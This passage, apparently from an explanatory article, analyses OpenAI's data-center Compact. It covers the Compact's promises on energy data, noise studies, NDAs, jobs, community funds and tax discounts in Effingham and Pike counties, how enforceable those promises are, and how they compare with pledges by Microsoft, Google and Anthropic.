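Residents can check these trade-offs only if OpenAI publishes good data. When the company announced its Effingham plan in July, it had released only vague consumption figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Project Camellia" in Georgia secures a massive 3.2-gigawatt power deal*. Publishing each site's water and electricity use would be an improvement, but a yearly electricity total wouldn't show whether a campus had cut its use on the hottest afternoons. OpenAI would need to publish hourly figures, or at least its use at times of peak demand, to show that.

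Deutscher reports that OpenAI will share noise projections before construction begins, but OpenAI itself promises independent studies "before operations begin and annually afterward". A study before construction could lead to quieter fans or a different layout. Once the campus is built, a study can measure the actual sound, but changes are more expensive. Neither kind of study sets a noise limit, whereas Saline Township's settlement sets one of 55 decibels that a court can enforce.

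In the same sentence, OpenAI promises to publish construction plans before operations begin. It probably means to publish them earlier than that, since it also says residents will have a say while plans can still change, but the wording would allow it to wait until the buildings are finished. The local compacts could set a deadline, such as 90 days before the first permit application.

### The end of NDAs, with exceptions

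OpenAI says it will not use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with public officials and will allow "only narrow protections" for legitimate security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information. *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers* (Sataua, 2026) describes the promise slightly differently, saying that OpenAI will not require officials to sign an NDA as a condition of talks.

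The term "competitively sensitive" could cover a lot of information. Van Brimmer (2026) explains in *OpenAI in Georgia* that OpenAI insisted on NDAs in Effingham County while it compared several sites, because secrecy protected its bargaining position. Brandt Herndon, who runs the county's industrial development authority, told Van Brimmer that about 75% of his projects involve NDAs. Companies often use them to keep landowners from raising their prices. OpenAI could argue that the location of its next campus, its land offers and the tax breaks it wants are all competitively sensitive. If it did, the exceptions would cover most of what Effingham residents wished they had known.

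How Effingham approved the campus also suggests that NDAs were only part of the problem. OpenAI released Herndon from his agreement on 13 July, eight days before the authority's vote. Some county officials who knew about the project had never signed an NDA. They told The Current GA they had kept quiet because they didn't want to scare OpenAI away.

The authority emailed notice of the meeting to seven people three business days in advance and called the data center "Project Gateway". Three OpenAI representatives attended, but no members of the public did. Two people familiar with the planning said OpenAI had chosen the date.

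The project needed no rezoning either, because Effingham had made data centers a permitted use on industrial land in late 2024, about a year before OpenAI first contacted the county. A developer that needs a zoning vote usually has to reveal its plans at a public hearing. Effingham held no such hearing on the project, so secrecy had a larger effect.

OpenAI held an open house on 23 July, two days after the vote, and more than 100 people protested outside. The day before, OpenAI had written that "showing up early is the right way to build trust". The design and financing were unfinished, so residents could still influence how the campus looked and operated, but not the choice of Effingham County. Under the Compact, OpenAI could still sign a deal before talking to residents, though without an NDA, unless it also agreed to talk to them first.

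### Jobs and yearly reports

OpenAI promises to publish the number of jobs it expects to create at each campus, work with unions and training providers, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. The yearly reports are useful because job forecasts for data centers vary so much. In Effingham County, OpenAI officials expect about 400 permanent workers at first and up to 1,000 later, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County*. The agreement with the development authority commits the company to 400 jobs, 80 in each of five phases, so the county has no contractual claim to the other 600.

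Those five phases involve $20 billion of investment, so the agreement requires one job for every $50 million invested. Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years. In Pike County, OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs during the buildout and 2,500 operating jobs afterward.

The Compact offers less outside scrutiny than OpenAI had already promised Effingham. In July the company promised the county a yearly public audit by an independent firm. The published summary of the Compact promises yearly reports, which OpenAI can write itself. An independent auditor would be more likely to report a missed target, even if OpenAI paid for the audit, as it told Axios it would in Effingham.

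### The money for Effingham and Pike counties

OpenAI has promised Effingham County $80 million over the life of the project for schools, health care, housing and other local needs. If the campus operates for the 25 years of its power contract, this averages $3.2 million a year, or about $43 for each of the county's 75,000 residents.

The first large grant, $4.8 million, pays for free breakfast and lunch for all 14,000 students for one school year, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals* (2026). Repeating it every year for 25 years would cost $120 million at current prices, more than the whole fund. The grant will help families this year, but the county will have to find other money or give up other projects if it wants the meals to continue.

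The property tax payments are much larger. The development authority expects about $870 million over 15 years, after agreeing to charge OpenAI half the usual rate on its buildings and equipment. The discount is worth roughly another $870 million, more than ten times the community fund. Officials can fairly reply that without a discount OpenAI might have built elsewhere and paid them nothing.

The county estimates that the average homeowner's property taxes will fall by 40%. A homeowner who now pays $2,000 would save $800 a year, which would outweigh a fairly large increase in electricity costs. The authority also structured the payments to keep the campus off the list of taxable property, which protects a state grant that the school district receives for having a small tax base.

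These benefits are concentrated in one county, while any effect on bills would reach all of Georgia Power's customers. A family in Atlanta would get no property tax cut or school meals from the project. The terms of the power contract therefore matter more to most Georgians than the community fund does.

In Pike County, OpenAI has promised a $40 million community fund on top of an earlier $40 million from SB Energy. The two companies have committed $6 million to childcare, which families there said was a priority, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines. OpenAI will publish a yearly report on local hiring, community investment, water and energy.

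### Campuses outside the Compact

Very few of OpenAI's known sites meet the Compact's conditions, because other companies own or operate most of them. Even Effingham may not qualify, since OpenAI has not decided who will operate it. The Compact also applies to future campuses, so it will mainly affect places OpenAI has not yet named.

Residents near the other sites still have the January pledge, which covers every Stargate campus. EconoTimes reports that the Compact extends that earlier work, so OpenAI presumably still stands by the pledge. The pledge doesn't mention noise studies, NDAs or financial assurances, but Pike County has its own list of promises, which covers some of these.

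The ownership condition could also encourage OpenAI to lease campuses from other companies, because leasing would let it avoid the promises if they cost money. This is unlikely to decide how it builds, since it has better reasons to lease, such as sharing the construction debt. But whatever the reason for a lease, the promises would not cover the host town. OpenAI could fix this by requiring landlords to accept the Compact's terms in their leases. It would have plenty of bargaining power as the main tenant of campuses worth tens of billions of dollars.

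### Who can enforce the promises

A town generally can't sue a company for breaking a promise in a press release. It needs a contract, a permit condition or a law. Effingham County shows how unevenly these cover OpenAI's commitments:

- Georgia Power can enforce the power contract, including the minimum terms and the financial assurances.
- The development authority can enforce the jobs and investment in its 26-page agreement.
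- The $80 million community fund is not in that agreement, according to The Current GA. An OpenAI vice president, Aaron McLear, said the money would be forthcoming.
- The yearly audit would reveal a broken promise but would not by itself carry a penalty.

A person familiar with the talks told The Current GA that the fund had grown from $20 million to $80 million during the last days of negotiation. The haste may explain why the fund isn't in the agreement. The agreement is with Octans GA LLC, a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI. If an affiliate breaks a contract, the other side can usually recover money only from the affiliate's own assets, unless the parent has guaranteed its obligations.

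State oversight of the power contract may also be weaker than the word "approved" suggests. The Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center* (2026) reported in late August that the Public Service Commission had approved the contract. The Current GA had reported earlier that the commission could review the contract but not veto it. If that is right, officials probably checked the contract against the state's rules but did not decide whether Georgia should supply a campus of that size.

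OpenAI plans to record its Effingham commitments in a Georgia Community Compact and to produce a similar document in Ohio. Each could be binding if the county signed it and it included deadlines and penalties, but OpenAI has not said that either document will meet these conditions. The simplest test will be whether the $80 million appears in a signed document with a payment schedule.

### The name "compute campus" and the critics

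OpenAI introduced the term "compute campus" in the same announcement. It argues that the name reflects an economic role beyond the buildings, because specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades create lasting work for skilled staff and local suppliers. This is partly true, because a data center replaces its chips every few years and needs workers to install them. But the 400 jobs in the Effingham agreement are few for a 1,400-acre site.

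Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem". He compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta, which left people with the same social media company. He also thought "campus" was a poor choice because it "implies a university, not a warehouse". He believed rebranding works best after a company has improved its product.

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected the name to confuse residents at first but not to change their opinion. He said they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

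An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune in response that the goal was lasting local jobs and economic development, with communities having a say in how the company builds. This doesn't address Adamson's objection to the word. The Compact is a better answer, because by his own standard OpenAI could justify a new name if it kept its promises first. The Compact also addresses two of Steinhauser's three complaints, water and energy costs, but it can do little about the third, the size of the buildings.

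Critics also say OpenAI acted only because voters had punished the industry. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, reports that the company says it was already working on the pledges before the vote. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave a different impression when he wrote on LinkedIn the same day that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action".

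Both statements can be true if OpenAI wrote the promises earlier and chose that week to publish them. The evidence supports OpenAI's account of when it drafted them. Many of the terms had appeared in its Georgia and Ohio promises in July and August, and Slashdot carried a story about a possible change to "AI compute campuses" on 2 November, the day before the vote. But opposition to data centers had been growing all year, so early drafting doesn't show that OpenAI acted without political pressure. Lehane also acknowledged that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future, and noise studies and water plans can't do much about those worries.

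### What OpenAI wants lawmakers to require

OpenAI published a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint with the Compact. It argues that voluntary promises need support from federal, state and local rules, and it asks governments to apply some of them to the whole industry. According to Deutscher and EconoTimes, the main proposals are:

- State utility commissions should require large customers to cover their electricity costs and provide financial assurances.
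- Lawmakers should limit NDAs between developers and public officials.
- Developers should report publicly on water, energy, noise and hiring.
- Governments should publish the terms of tax incentives, attach measurable commitments and recover the benefits if a developer falls short.
- Campuses that can safely cut their power use should get easier grid connections.
- Developers should share their purchasing plans early so that local suppliers can compete.
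- Congress should speed up transmission upgrades and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity.

Such laws would solve much of the ownership problem, because they would apply to Oracle, SB Energy and Microsoft as well as OpenAI. They would also make the promises enforceable. The proposal to recover tax benefits could matter in places like Effingham County, where the tax discount is much larger than the community fund.

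The Blueprint would help OpenAI too. OpenAI has already promised to pay these costs, so it would prefer that its competitors pay them as well. Easier connections would reward the flexible load that OpenAI has agreed to in Georgia, and new transmission lines and tax incentives would lower its costs, partly at taxpayers' expense. This is ordinary lobbying, and it doesn't make the consumer protections less useful. A state could adopt the rules on assurances and NDAs without giving data centers faster connections.

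The proposals that Deutscher and EconoTimes list are almost entirely about how companies build, and none would let residents reject a campus. Hinojosa also wants residents to have a say in whether a campus is built.

### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft made its promise a week before OpenAI's January pledge. It said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centers that cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*. OpenAI says Microsoft's commitments also apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI, so Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has some protection even though the Compact doesn't cover it.

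Microsoft went further than OpenAI on taxes. In *Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), it said it would not ask towns to reduce its local property taxes. Six months later, OpenAI accepted a 50% discount in Effingham County.

Google promised on 5 November to pay all the electricity costs of its new data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades, Deutscher reported. Because the promise covers a single site, it is easier to check than a national one, but other towns can learn little from it about what they would get.

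Anthropic has made the strongest promise on wholesale prices. In *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* (February 2026), it said it would pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and would bring new power generation online to match their needs. Where the new generation isn't ready, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand had raised prices, and cover that amount. The commitment includes data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's use. The company said only that it was exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

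In the example of the household whose bill rose from $900 to $950, Anthropic's approach would require the data center to pay for the effect of the higher wholesale price, and OpenAI's would not. The amount is hard to calculate because hot summers, fuel costs and other new customers also affect prices. Monitoring Analytics has shown that an independent body can estimate the effect for a whole region, but dividing that estimate among individual companies would be harder. A utility or regulator would still have to get the money to the customers who had paid the higher price.
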